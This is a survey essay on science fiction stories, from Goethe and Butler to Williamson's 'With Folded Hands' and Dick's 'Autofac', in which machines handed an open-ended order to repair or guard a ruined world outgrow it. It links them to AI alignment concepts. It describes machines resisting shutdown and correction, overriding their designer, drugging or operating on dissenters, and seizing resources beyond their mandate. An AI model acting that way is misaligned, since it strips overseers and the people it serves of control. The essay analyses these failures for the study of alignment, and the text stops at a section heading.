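# Stories in which a ruined Earth is handed to machines that outgrow their instructions

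## The storyline and its parts

In a recurring science fiction plot, people ruin the Earth by war, waste or overuse, then give machines a broad order to repair it, or at least to look after the survivors. The machines go further than anyone intended or develop goals that nobody gave them. Parts of this plot have appeared in print since the 1860s, and writers still use it in 2026. It overlaps with the better-known story of the robot uprising, but here the machines start out as helpers and may go on helping, in their own way, to the end. Artificial intelligence researchers are also interested in the plot because it illustrates a technical problem in a form anyone can follow: a capable system may do great harm while carrying out its instructions.

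### Five steps

In its complete form the plot has five steps: ruin, handover, open-ended mandate, departure from the order, and outcome.

It matters who caused the ruin. If people ruined the Earth themselves, they are in a poor position to insist on running the repair, and a machine in the story can use that as an argument against them.

At the handover, people give machines a task. In the largest versions the task is planetary management, which means controlling the systems a whole world depends on, such as climate, food, industry and wildlife. The idea has a history outside fiction. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether language models' ecologically sound decisions hold up under pressure, opens with the American designer R. Buckminster Fuller, who in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* expected computers to help people make the most rational decisions about the planet. In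 the stories the machines make the decisions themselves and act on them, so it matters whether anyone can still stop them. An engineer may have a switch, or everyone who knew how to stop them may be dead.

A mandate is the order or purpose that people give a machine when they hand over the task. An open-ended mandate, such as "protect people" or "make it as good as possible", has no point at which the job counts as done. Its opposite is a bounded task, which has a stated target, limited means and an end, such as "Plant ten thousand oaks on this hillside by March, using the seedlings in the shed, and then shut down". "Restore the forest" is open-ended because a forest can always be larger or healthier.

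The departure from the order is whatever the machine does that its makers did not want. The outcome is everyone's situation at the end of the story. People may win back control, settle into the machine's care, or die out while the machine keeps running. Some authors do not treat the departure as a disaster and present the machine's rule as a happy ending.

### The broom that could not stop

Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice", 1797) is the simplest case of an order without a stopping point. A magician's apprentice tries out his absent master's spell on an old broom, ordering it to fetch water. Lucian, a second-century satirist, had already told a version with an enchanted pestle.

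The apprentice has memorised the master's words and procedure. He commands the broom to stand on two legs and take the water pot, so that water may flow *zum Zwecke*, "for the purpose", and pour into the bath. The order gives a purpose but doesn't specify how much water to bring. The broom runs to the river and back, and by its second trip the basin is swelling and every bowl is full. The apprentice shouts at it to stand still because "we have had our fill", a limit he never included in the order. He could still have stopped it with the word that turns it back into a broom, but he has forgotten it. The order lacks a stopping point, and the only person present has no other way to stop the work.

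What he does next is instructive. He accuses the broom of spite, is frightened by its face and its look, and calls it a creature from hell that refuses to listen. Yet the broom is doing exactly what it did on its first trip, when he was delighted with it. The poem does speak of spirits, but it gives them no aim apart from fetching water, and the malice is entirely the apprentice's reading. The broom has no will of its own. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and carry water, so that his attempt to stop the work by force doubles the number of workers. Only the returning master can send the brooms back to their corner. He does it in a few words, and adds that the old master alone calls up spirits *zu seinem Zwecke*, "for his purpose", which repeats the apprentice's own word. (Richard Stokes's English version leaves the phrase out.)

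The damage is limited to a flooded house, not a ruined world. The poem's happy ending depends on one person who knows the word, and a story about a whole planet may have no such person.

Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) proposed this version as a better picture of AI going wrong than the Terminator. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the long-term risks of AI. The broom pursues its objective too effectively, and Soares stressed that it does not "rebel" at any point.

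### An invented example: smoke over a city

An invented example helps show the difference between a bounded and an open-ended order. A city has a smoke index of 100, and its council puts a machine in charge of the air. The machine can lower the index to 60 by fitting filters to the chimneys, to 10 by closing the factories (the rest comes from kitchens and stoves), or to 0 by removing the inhabitants.

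| Action | Smoke index | Satisfies "below 70" | Satisfies "as low as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | no | no |
| Fit filters | 60 | yes | no |
| Close the factories | 10 | yes | no |
| Remove the inhabitants | 0 | yes | yes |

"Below 70" gives the machine no reason to go beyond the filters, and even a slight preference for cheap or quick work will make it stop there. The instruction still allows it to empty the city, since an index of 0 is also below 70. Under "as low as possible", the machine has to remove the inhabitants, because that lowers the index to 0, while closing the factories lowers it only to 10 and the filters leave it higher still.

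The result depends on what the machine can do. If it could only fit filters, "as low as possible" would mean 60, and the council would never notice anything wrong with its wording. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this point. The smoke index is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people care about, and it carries a limited amount of information about what they care about. Under the paper's assumptions, unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about a catastrophe. If designers restrict the agent's capabilities enough, maximising the same flawed proxy can still improve on the present.

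Suppose the machine has emptied the city and some families want to come home. Under "as low as possible", their first cooking fire is a failure, so closing the roads becomes part of the machine's job. The machine also has a reason to stop the council from switching it off, because the inhabitants would then return, the factories would reopen, and the index would climb back towards 100. Both reasons follow from the order, without anyone having to give the machine a fear of death or a dislike of families. Under "below 70", however, the families can stay where they are, the filters hold the index at 60, and the council can switch the machine off that evening.

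Even this modest order is less safe than it looks. An order to *keep* the index below 70, unlike one to *bring* it below 70, never finishes, so the machine has some reason to stay switched on in case a filter breaks. Soares points out that even a task that seems limited, such as "fill one cauldron", can lead a machine to do too much if it makes its chance of success as high as it can. If that chance is 99.9 per cent and the machine has resources to spare, it will fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks. In the smoke city, gauges err, so after a reading of 60 the machine might put the chance that the true figure is below 70 at 99 per cent. Closing the factories would raise that chance, so it closes them. A bounded task therefore needs limited means and an end as well as a target, such as "fit filters, touch nothing else, report on Friday and stop".

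There is some evidence that existing systems can stop keeping to a bounded target. According to *BioBlue* (2025), language models appear to balance several limited objectives, but over long interactions they drift towards increasing a single measure without limit. The drift is most marked when the models have several objectives at once. These test results are little evidence of how a machine in charge of a city would behave, but they suggest that carefully worded initial instructions may not be enough.

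### Three kinds of departure, and how they differ from a revolt

Goethe's broom and the smoke machine go wrong by carrying out their orders exactly as given, far beyond what their makers wanted.

In reinterpretation, the machine keeps the order but changes what its words cover, for instance from "a human" to "humanity". Suppose the council had told its machine to protect the health of the inhabitants. If the machine comes to count everyone who will live in the city over the next thousand years as inhabitants, it can justify driving today's residents from their homes for the sake of the far larger number to come. It can also quote the order in its defence, which makes it hard for the people it drives out to win the argument.

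A machine may also develop wants of its own, which are neither part of its order nor a means of carrying it out. If the smoke machine kept the streets empty because it had come to enjoy the quiet, no reading of "as low as possible" would explain its conduct. This is easy to confuse with overfulfilment, because a machine may resist being switched off for the sake of its job or for its own sake, and the two look alike from outside. One way to tell them apart would be to offer the machine a successor that will do the same job better, since a machine that protects itself only for the sake of the job should step aside.

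These stories differ from the standard revolt of mistreated servants, for which Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) is the usual model. Servants who revolt understand what their masters want and refuse to do it because of how their masters treat them. A machine that overfulfils its order refuses nothing, so treating it better would not prevent the damage. A machine that reinterprets its order may consider itself the most loyal servant of all, but it disagrees with people about what the order means. A machine that develops wants of its own comes closest to revolt, because it puts something above the order, but its new aims can arise without any grievance and can persist however well it is treated.

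The remedies also differ. Better treatment might have prevented a servants' revolt. A numerical target and a stopping point would have fixed the smoke machine. A machine that reinterprets its instructions needs fixed definitions, or someone with the authority to rule on them. If a machine has aims of its own, rewording its instructions may not help, because the aims did not come from them. Many stories combine these cases, and a machine that starts by taking its order too far can end up with aims unrelated to it.

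### Terms from AI research

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that whose intentions count depends on the context. In the smoke city, the council, the factory owners and the families with stoves might disagree about whose intentions should count. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was concerned with the same match in 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine.

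An instrumental goal, such as staying switched on, is one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contrasts such goals with final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and lists resources, information and open options as other possible instrumental goals. The smoke machine's interest in its off switch is instrumental.

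A machine will not necessarily seize everything that would be useful to it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the argument that, for a wide range of goals, an agent improves its chances by preserving itself and is therefore likely to do so. The inference weakens once the agent has several goals, because one of them may be respect for what people prefer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money. It would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The smoke machine's conduct follows so neatly from its order because it cares about nothing except the index. Machines with a different design might behave otherwise. An article in Scientific American describes one that aims at whatever people value but is unsure what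 that is. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, since a person who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent a mistake.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training cases and pursues it in new cases where it is wrong. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, which distinguishes it from the smoke council's mistake. In CoinRun, a simple video game that *Institutional AI* (2026) describes, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved it, the trained agents still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Thorstad cites a case closer to the present subject, in which an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful chopped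 them as fast as it could in new surroundings and deforested the area. He adds that many known examples involve very simple systems, and that none involves an error near the scale a catastrophe would require.

Goal misgeneralisation is one way a machine could acquire something like wants of its own. In one talk, Soares dismisses the idea that a program will spontaneously develop human-like desires or break free of its code, but he expects that training alone will tend to produce systems whose goals match the designers' during training and differ from them later. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that love, make art and use birth control.

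In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Pretraining is relevant to a study of fiction because this text can include stories about machines.

### Which works, and why these

This report covers stories in which machines are given a world to maintain, and works that illustrate one step of the plot unusually clearly. Goethe's poem is in the second group, as are a few stories in which the machine runs something much smaller than a planet. Most stories about killer robots fit neither group. Readers can use this selection to compare how writers word the mandate and what happens as a result, but not to judge how common the plot is or whether writers have favoured gloomy endings over cheerful ones.

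## Machines that keep people alive, 1863 to 1935

Goethe's apprentice ordered a broom to fill a bath. Between 1863 and 1935, writers gave machines the much larger job of feeding, housing and looking after a whole people, though for most of that time nobody in their stories ordered the machines to do it. People's dependence on machines appeared first, in the 1860s, followed by a spoiled Earth in 1909 and machines with a will of their own in 1920. The broad, open-ended order, which later writers put at the centre of the plot, came last, in a magazine story of 1935.

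### People as domestic animals

In June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius. Its author was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his late twenties who had gone to work in New Zealand and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* there. Butler asks what kind of creature will follow man as master of the Earth, and answers that people are building it.

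He traces the descent of machines from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Machines have changed faster than animals and plants. Their usefulness to people determines which kinds survive, as natural selection does for living things. The watch, for instance, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks.

People also keep adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expects self-regulation to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicts that people will eventually be the inferior race, and will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people now. He thinks they may be better off that way. The machines will have good reason to be kind, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. To illustrate this dependence, he imagines every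 animal in Great Britain except man dying while the country is cut off from foreign trade. The loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

That protection lasts only until machines can reproduce without human help. Butler argues that people have every reason to make this possible, and that machines already help to make other machines.

Butler argues that power passes to machines through a long series of improvements, each of which suits the person who makes it. No one gives an order, and the machines want nothing. He describes their minds as perpetually calm, without ambition, jealousy or regret. At the end of the letter he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, the servitude has already begun. Unlike the smoke machine in the invented example, which had a reason to guard its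 off switch against the council, Butler's machines don't need to guard anything, because people can no longer do without them.

He was at least partly joking, since he also claims in the letter that meat-eating has made farm animals happier, and regrets that the courtship of steam engines still seems remote. He also seems to have liked trying out a position to see where it led. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, traces several changes in his views. In a letter of 1865 he treated machines as extensions of the human body that would make people stronger and cleverer, but by 1872 he was worried again. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the period, he had published an anonymous dialogue before the Cellarius letter in which one speaker defends Darwin and the other attacks him.

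Butler recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* that the Cellarius letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. Three chapters of the finished book, published in 1872, develop the letter's argument and supply profit as the motive, which he had only touched on before. People spend enormous labour and thought on making machines "breed" better because they believe it pays. Butler now compares machines to parasites that feed on people's preference for material over spiritual interests.

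He also answers the objection that no machine gives birth to a machine like itself. Many living things don't reproduce alone either, he replies. Flowers need bees, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. He thinks a complicated machine is more like a city than a single animal, and he points out that other machines helped to make nearly every machine that exists. If that counts as reproduction, machines need only a sufficiently complete set of factories to reproduce.

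Once machines make the weak as effective as the strong, natural selection no longer works against weakness. Butler feared that over many generations the human body might become a mere remnant. George Eliot raised the same worry in 1879 and added mass unemployment. In a 1933 story by the American writer Laurence Manning, robots from another world are amused to hear that humans consider themselves the masters of their machines, since the humans do all the feeding and tending.

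### Life inside the Machine

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) draws on Butler's idea that people would become the domestic animals of machines. Taylor and Dorin point out that Forster acknowledged the debt. In the story, people live underground, one to a room, in cities that look alike all over the world. Vashti, who lectures on music, has a son, Kuno, in the opposite hemisphere. When he says he wants to see the surface, she tells him that it is only dust and mud, with no life left, and that the outer air would kill him.

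In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", an airship passes over ruined cities beside shrunken rivers and Himalayan slopes left bare because people pulped the forests for newspaper. The narrator says humanity "had exploited the riches of nature too far". But Forster doesn't make this damage the reason people handed control to the Machine. Before the handover, they had built racing aeroplanes to keep pace with the sun. When that failed, scientists retreated underground to work on problems they were certain of solving.

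The surface is also less ruined than Vashti believes. Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft and comes out in a grassy hollow in Wessex, with ferns at its edge and low hills beyond. The outside air hurts him badly, and he survives by breathing the artificial air that rushes out of the shaft. He tells Vashti, his mother, that a woman answered his call for help and died there. She concludes that he is mad, and no other character reports living people on the surface, so his account is the only evidence of them. After the authorities abolish respirators, nobody can go up to check.

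The Machine supplies almost everything. Buttons in each room bring food, clothing, music, literature, hot and cold baths, and conversation with friends. The Machine also provides air and light, and lowers a medical apparatus from the ceiling when someone is ill. It can provide death on request, but it refuses Vashti because the death rate may not exceed the birth rate. A human Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press in any situation. Forster never quotes an original order given to the Machine. The closest he comes is Kuno's remark that people created it to do their will but can no longer make it do so.

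In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the work of keeping people supplied never ends, and its purpose changes over the generations. Airships still cross the world nearly empty because keeping the service going is easier than cutting it. Every bed is the same size because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. The society kills babies who promise to be strong, on the argument that an athlete would never be happy in a room. People used to adjust the Machine to their needs, but now they adapt to it, and eventually they pray to it.

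Forster's Machine is indifferent to people, and has no more of a grudge against Kuno than Goethe's broom has against the apprentice. Kuno comes close to giving it a will when he complains that it develops, but not on human lines, yet he also says that it would let people die if it could work without them. The most frightening scene fits this reading too. While Kuno is on the surface, long white worms come up the shaft and drag him below. They belong to the Mending Apparatus, which has just repaired the hole he made, and they are clearing the site, so they drag down brushwood and bundles of fern with him before the metal stopper closes over the shaft again. The desire for revenge comes from people, who suspect sabotage when the beds stop arriving and shout for vengeance in the Machine's name.

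The beds stop arriving because the Mending Apparatus has itself broken down. This is the one fault the system cannot survive, because every new fault now goes unrepaired and the faults add up. People can't make the repairs themselves, because the designers who understood the whole system are dead and each of their successors has mastered only part of the directions they left. Complaining is useless too, since the Central Committee accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the body that people are complaining about.

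The early signs of failure are trivial, such as gasping noises in the music, mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. People protest at each one, get used to it and forget it, so they miss the warning. Even after the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, a popular lecturer is applauded for proposing that everyone wait patiently for its recovery. Then the air turns foul, communication breaks down across the world, and the central power station in France fails. Nobody in the story shut the Machine down or knew how to. Kuno and Vashti die together among the crowds in the tunnels. He believes that the people hiding above ground will begin again without a Machine, while she expects some fool to restart it the next day.

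J. D. Bernal, a pioneer of crystallography, described a hopeful version of the machine that keeps people alive in a non-fiction book of 1929. He proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each with room for twenty or thirty thousand people. Because a globe would have to replace the whole Earth, it would repair its own skin, live on sunlight and recycle all its waste. Taylor and Dorin regard this as a development of Forster's self-maintaining Machine. But Bernal thought a globe that only kept life going indefinitely would hardly be worth building. He wanted the colonists to enlarge their globes, build new ones and travel between them. The machinery would serve the colonists' own projects, which Forster's people no longer have.

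### Where a machine's will might come from

Neither Butler nor Forster explained how a machine could come to want something. The economist Alfred Marshall suggested how this might happen around 1867, in a paper for a Cambridge debating club. His imaginary machine had a brain of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned at once, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned which things go together. Marshall supposed that it could make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would probably run longest, and their descendants would inherit what he called "accumulated instinct". A line of such machines might therefore come to seek fuel although nobody had told them to. Soares's comparison between training and evolution, a century and a half later, rests on the same reasoning. Marshall's paper had little influence because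 it stayed unpublished until 1994.

Karel Čapek gave robots a will more directly in his play *R.U.R.*, which was published in 1920, first performed in 1921, and brought the word "robot" into English. As Taylor and Dorin summarise it, a factory mass-produces artificial workers from biochemical material. They look human, but their makers have left out feelings and the ability to reproduce, which cheap labour does not need. The world is not in ruins at the start, and the robots' only task is to do people's work. Then one of the factory's scientists experiments with giving them more human-like feelings, including pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and rise against them.

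The robots' will to revolt comes from a change that a scientist deliberately made to their design, though he did not intend the result. It does not come from their orders, since no reading of "work in the factory" leads to an attack on the factory. The scientist's experiment complicates the usual view of the play as a revolt of mistreated servants, because robots without feelings could have endured the same treatment forever without resenting it. The factory could have prevented the revolt either by treating its workers better or by leaving their design alone.

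Čapek also gives people a way to stop the robots, although a slow one. Robots do most of the production, but making the living material requires a complicated formula that the factory's late founder wrote down and his successors keep in a safe. When the robots surround the factory, the people inside realise that this document is all they have to bargain with. Without it the robots can make no more of their kind and will die out as the present models fail. That does little to protect the people inside, however, because the robots outside still work. Butler had predicted that machines would need people for reproduction and that people would foolishly put an end to that need. In Čapek's play, people have kept the formula secret and try to bargain with it. Taylor and Dorin find no other author in their survey who seriously considers controlling the machines' reproduction. They count the play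 among the works in which humanity's influence outlasts its extinction through the machines it made.

### An order to improve

John W. Campbell, later the most influential magazine editor in American science fiction, was twenty-two when he published "The Last Evolution" in 1932. Its narrator is the last thinking machine on Earth. According to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, people built machines that could think and act with complete independence, and most people then became "quite useless" because no productive work remained. Taylor and Dorin put more weight on the cooperation between people and machines, in which human creativity complements the machines' logic. Both accounts can be true if a few people kept inventing while the rest were idle.

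In this story, invaders from another solar system attack and ruin the Earth. The machines design a more intelligent machine to stop the invaders, which designs a better one, and so on. The final machine drives the invaders off, but by then it is the only surviving species on the planet. The last two humans comfort each other with the thought that the machines are the children of men and will carry evolution further.

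The machines' task is to repel an invasion, and it ends when the invaders are gone. They neither exceed nor reinterpret it, but the people they are defending still die. Campbell treats this as sad but not as a betrayal. The machines redesign themselves only as a means of beating the enemy.

Three years later, in "The Machine", he made self-improvement the machine's instruction. The story appeared in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, according to Telltale Books' page on *The Machine*. In Taylor and Dorin's account, a human-like race on a distant planet designs a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine meets all the people's basic needs. They spend their time on physical games and love affairs, lose their intelligence, their manners and the ability to look after themselves, and begin to worship the machine. It concludes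 that its presence is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently.

The task is an early and particularly clear example of an open-ended mandate. Suppose the makers could measure the machine's ability and gave the original a score of 100. The order "Build a machine that scores 150" would be finished at 150. "Build a machine better than yourself" might first produce one that scores 110. If the order passes to that machine, the next one has to beat 110, and each success raises the target. Even the smoke council's "as low as possible" had a floor, because an index cannot fall below zero, but the wording of an order to surpass oneself sets no limit. It also doesn't specify what the machine should get better at, and the makers become less able to judge as the machine outgrows them.

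That order does not include caring for a people or leaving them. How to classify the departure depends on what "better" means. If a better machine is one that does more good for the people around it, the machine has reinterpreted its task and decided that it helps them most by leaving. If "better" means only more capable, its concern for their independence is an aim of its own, and a kind one. Taylor and Dorin's account fits either reading, but it rules out a selfish machine that pursues survival or power for its own sake, since this one gives up its position voluntarily.

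Campbell's machine behaves unusually well for a machine in fiction. Butler thought people might have to destroy their machines to be free of them, but this one sees the problem and leaves. Jack Williamson's humanoids, a decade or so later, give care just as total and refuse to go. Although Campbell's machine leaves for people's benefit, its departure affects them much as the end of Forster's story affects his characters. They have forgotten how to provide for themselves, and the machine that provided for them is gone. They also had no part in the decision, and could neither have stopped the machine nor made it stay. As Taylor and Dorin note, people may choose to separate from machines in *Erewhon* and in Bernal's book, whereas Campbell gives the choice to the machine.

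Campbell wrote two sequels, "The Invaders" and "Rebellion", whose titles suggest that independence does not come easily. Later collections reprint the three stories together, according to mporcius (2021), a blogger who read them in the original magazines.

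## Factories and guardians left running after a war, 1947 to 1958

After the Second World War and the atomic bomb, writers could have people destroy their own planet within months and leave survivors who needed machines to clear the rubble or feed them. None of the earlier stories in this report begins with people wrecking their world and then turning to machines to repair it. Forster's people had stripped the mountains of trees, but they went underground for other reasons, and in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" invaders did the damage.

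Campbell's *Astounding Science-Fiction* published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947. In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson recalls writing the story immediately after the war, when the shadow of the bomb had just fallen over science fiction.

### "Guard men from harm"

The ruined planet in "With Folded Hands" is Wing IV, a human colony with a long history of wars. An old man called Sledge describes its destruction to Underhill, who sells clumsy household robots in a small town on a planet 109 light-years away and has taken Sledge in as a lodger. Sixty years earlier, Sledge taught physics on Wing IV and published a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside the atom. He saw no use for the work at the time. The next year he realised that it showed how to split heavy atoms from a distance, but a publisher abroad had already reprinted the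 paper.

The war that followed lasted less than a year. Sledge thinks it probably started by accident, when a foreign experimenter blew up himself and a deposit of heavy ore, and his country's surviving forces struck back at the enemy they blamed. A beam of a few watts could split the silver in people's coins or the iodine in their thyroid glands, and slightly stronger beams set off the heavy ore in the ground. Most life on the planet died, and Sledge, who blamed his own discovery, lost his faith in people.

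He had spent the war underground designing robots to fight. Now he planned robots to clear the rubble and rebuild, a nearly finite task because there was only so much rubble to clear. But he also wanted to prevent anyone from using the new robots for war, and politicians and military adventurers were already pressing him for unrestricted ones to loot other planets. He fled to an island where the war had killed everyone and built the humanoids, small black robots with a permanent command, the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Protecting people, which had begun as a safeguard on the rebuilding work, became the robots' whole task, and it had no end because people can always come to harm.

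The command contains three verbs that can conflict. If a man tells a humanoid to hand him a knife, it can't both obey him and guard him. "Obey" comes before "guard", but the humanoids put protection first. Sledge's purpose more or less required this, since a robot that put obedience first would still follow a general into battle. Happiness isn't in the command, but the humanoids mention it constantly, and Sledge says he built them to ensure people's happiness as well as their safety. Once unhappiness counts as harm, guarding people includes changing how they feel.

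The humanoids arrive in Underhill's town as a business, offering every household a free trial and asking people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. Underhill's wife, Aurora, is delighted with a machine that cooks, does her hair and gives her daughter music lessons, and she cries when he wants to send it away. Butler had expected people to give up power this way, by accepting improvements that suited them. But those who refuse the humanoids lose their independence too. The humanoids take over the bank that holds Underhill's loans, assist the judges who hear his bankruptcy, and tell him that he has no real choice.

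Then they begin to take things away.

| What people lose | The reason |
|---|---|
| Driving | It is too dangerous for human beings |
| Wooden toy blocks | They are hard, and they may splinter |
| Bath taps they can turn themselves | Someone might try to drown himself |
| Sweets | Even slight overweight shortens life |
| Novels | They deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations |
| Laboratory science | Laboratories can produce new dangers |

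Each ban makes people a little safer, and the Prime Directive, like the smoke council's "as low as possible", sets no point at which people are safe enough. An order to keep accidental deaths in the town below five a year, for example, might have led to a ban on cars, but probably not on sweets.

People also give up activities that nobody forbids. Underhill's daughter Gay, who wanted to be a great musician, stops playing the violin because she could never play as well as her humanoid teacher. Sledge saw the same despair all over Wing IV when he finally toured the planet. The humanoids remove the danger from people's lives, along with most of the purpose, and then treat the resulting misery as another injury, using brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis.

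Sledge learned about this treatment only after a man crossed lava beds still burning with atomic fire to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the attacker, who afterwards couldn't remember why he had come and kept whispering that he was very happy. By their own standard they had helped him, but Sledge complains that he never meant anyone to apply the directive so thoroughly. Most of what the humanoids do overfulfils the directive in this way. They come closer to reinterpreting it when they treat discontent as a medical condition, because they stretch "harm" to cover a sane person's objection to them.

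### Why the inventor cannot change the order

A single brain on Wing IV, the Central, controls every humanoid on every planet. Sledge designed it to protect the Prime Directive from human interference, and it ended up protecting the directive from him too. He had given himself one privilege, which was that unless he asked, the humanoids were not to touch him, enter the place where he was, or limit his freedom. But when he went into the tower to alter the crucial relays, they overpowered him and put him on a ship. The privilege ranked below the directive, and they told him that he was as dangerous as anyone else if he wanted to change the directive.

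Sledge had reason not to leave himself a way to change the humanoids' order. The adventurers who wanted robots for looting would have looked for it, and he had just watched a planet die because other people could use his discovery. Any control a designer keeps over a machine can be misused by whoever captures the designer. His more avoidable mistake was to fix the order before he had seen how it affected people. He built the first humanoids alone on an empty island, then stayed at the Central improving them while they spread, and went to see how people lived only after someone had tried to kill him.

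Sledge built the humanoids to resist him, so they can do it without any love of life. Even if he hadn't, a machine that must guard people forever has an instrumental reason to stay in control. In his last attempt to stop them, he and Underhill build a device meant to turn the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas into helium and destroy the Central in the blast. The humanoid that breaks into the garage to stop them shows no anger. The device fails because the Central has a shield, which the humanoids developed after studying the equipment of a man who had come to kill Sledge.

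The humanoids had also known about the device all along. They let Sledge finish it because their power plants ran on heavy metals, which were in limited supply, whereas his invention could draw power from light atoms. Fuel was the only practical limit on their service that the story mentions, and the device he built to stop them removed it. The humanoid tells him that they can now serve people on every world of every star.

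Sledge then collapses, and the humanoid watches him fall. Since the directive is no longer in danger, his privilege applies again, and the machine may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks. To get treatment, he has to give up the privilege. By the next day he is cheerful, with a bandaged head, and a humanoid explains that they have removed a brain tumour that caused "certain persistent hallucinations". He no longer believes that he invented the humanoids. On the drive home, Underhill hurriedly assures his own humanoid that he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation.

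Williamson gave McCaffery two accounts of where the story came from. In one, it grew out of an unfinished piece about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, which made him think about the many ways in which people are inferior to machines. He wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. The other account was about his first three years, which he spent on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico. His mother was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers, mountain lions and bears, and apparently kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He couldn't hate the people who shut him in, because he loved them, and he said the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

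He noticed this connection only much later, so it is weak evidence of what was on his mind in 1947. But it helps explain why his machines are so gentle, which the bomb does not. In the same interview, he calls the idea of giving up technology wrongheaded and says the public has become too pessimistic about science. He objected instead to well-meaning guardians, which Isaac Asimov treated far more hopefully in the same years with his world-governing Machines.

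In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1948), people develop psychic powers. Campbell had suggested that Williamson read Joseph Rhine, who was investigating such powers at Duke University. Williamson was partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine, so he meant the humanoids to acquire the powers and use them to brainwash everyone. He wanted readers to see this ending through the eyes of people who wrongly believed they were happy. That left readers with few clues, and Williamson recalled that no two of some fifty newspaper reviews agreed on what had happened. McCaffery's reading is that the powers defeat the humanoids. Williamson tried a different solution in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

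### The factories that would not hand back control

Unlike the order given to Williamson's humanoids, the order given to the machines in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) has an end, but the way they carry it out keeps them from reaching it.

Dick, an American writer then in his twenties, had already imagined weapons that escape their makers' control. In "Second Variety" (1953), the United Nations side in a long war with the Soviet Union lets underground factories build and redesign small killing robots. The factories start making robots that look like a wounded soldier or a boy with a teddy bear, and these get into bunkers on both sides and kill everyone inside. By the end, the robots are making weapons to use against each other. The automatic factories in "Autofac" supply people instead of killing them, but they do nearly as much damage.

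The story takes place on Earth just after five years of nuclear war, on plains of slag and ash between bomb craters. At the start of the war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics put a worldwide network of automatic factories in charge of supplying the population. Driverless trucks still deliver food, clothing, medical supplies and radios to the settlements. The survivors want to run the factories themselves, but the war destroyed the knowledge of how to tell the network this. They can see that time is short, because the network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

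A factory representative, a talking machine on an upright frame, eventually explains when the network will shut down. It will stop when its production "merely duplicates outside production", in other words when people make the same goods for themselves. This is a sensible precaution, since nobody wants the milk to stop before there are cows. But the condition produces a loop:

1. The network supplies everything the settlements need.
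2. To keep doing so, its search teams look everywhere for raw materials and take what they find.
3. The settlements are left without the materials or machines to make their own goods.
4. The network samples outside production and finds none.
5. It therefore goes on supplying everything, and returns to the first step with less left in the ground.

In the terms used for the smoke machine, the order specifies an end but no limit on means, and the means prevent the end from being reached. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but the network as a whole has no limit, and the Institute gave it priority over people when both need the same resources. The shutdown test is also badly designed, because it measures what people produce while the network has all the equipment, and the survivors want to show what they could produce if they had it. Morrison, one of the survivors, asks why they can't simply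 take over the machines. The Institute could have allowed a trial that would have answered his question, for example by telling the network to hand over one factory for a year or to leave a fifth of every mine alone.

War damage is also an obstacle, and might by itself have kept production outside the network close to zero for years. From a helicopter, Morrison and O'Neill, the settlements' leading expert on the network, see a group of people living in the ruins of their old town with a few acres of drooping vegetables, some chickens and a sick-looking horse. They are too far from any factory to receive supplies, but they still can't rebuild with their bare hands.

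### Talking to a truck

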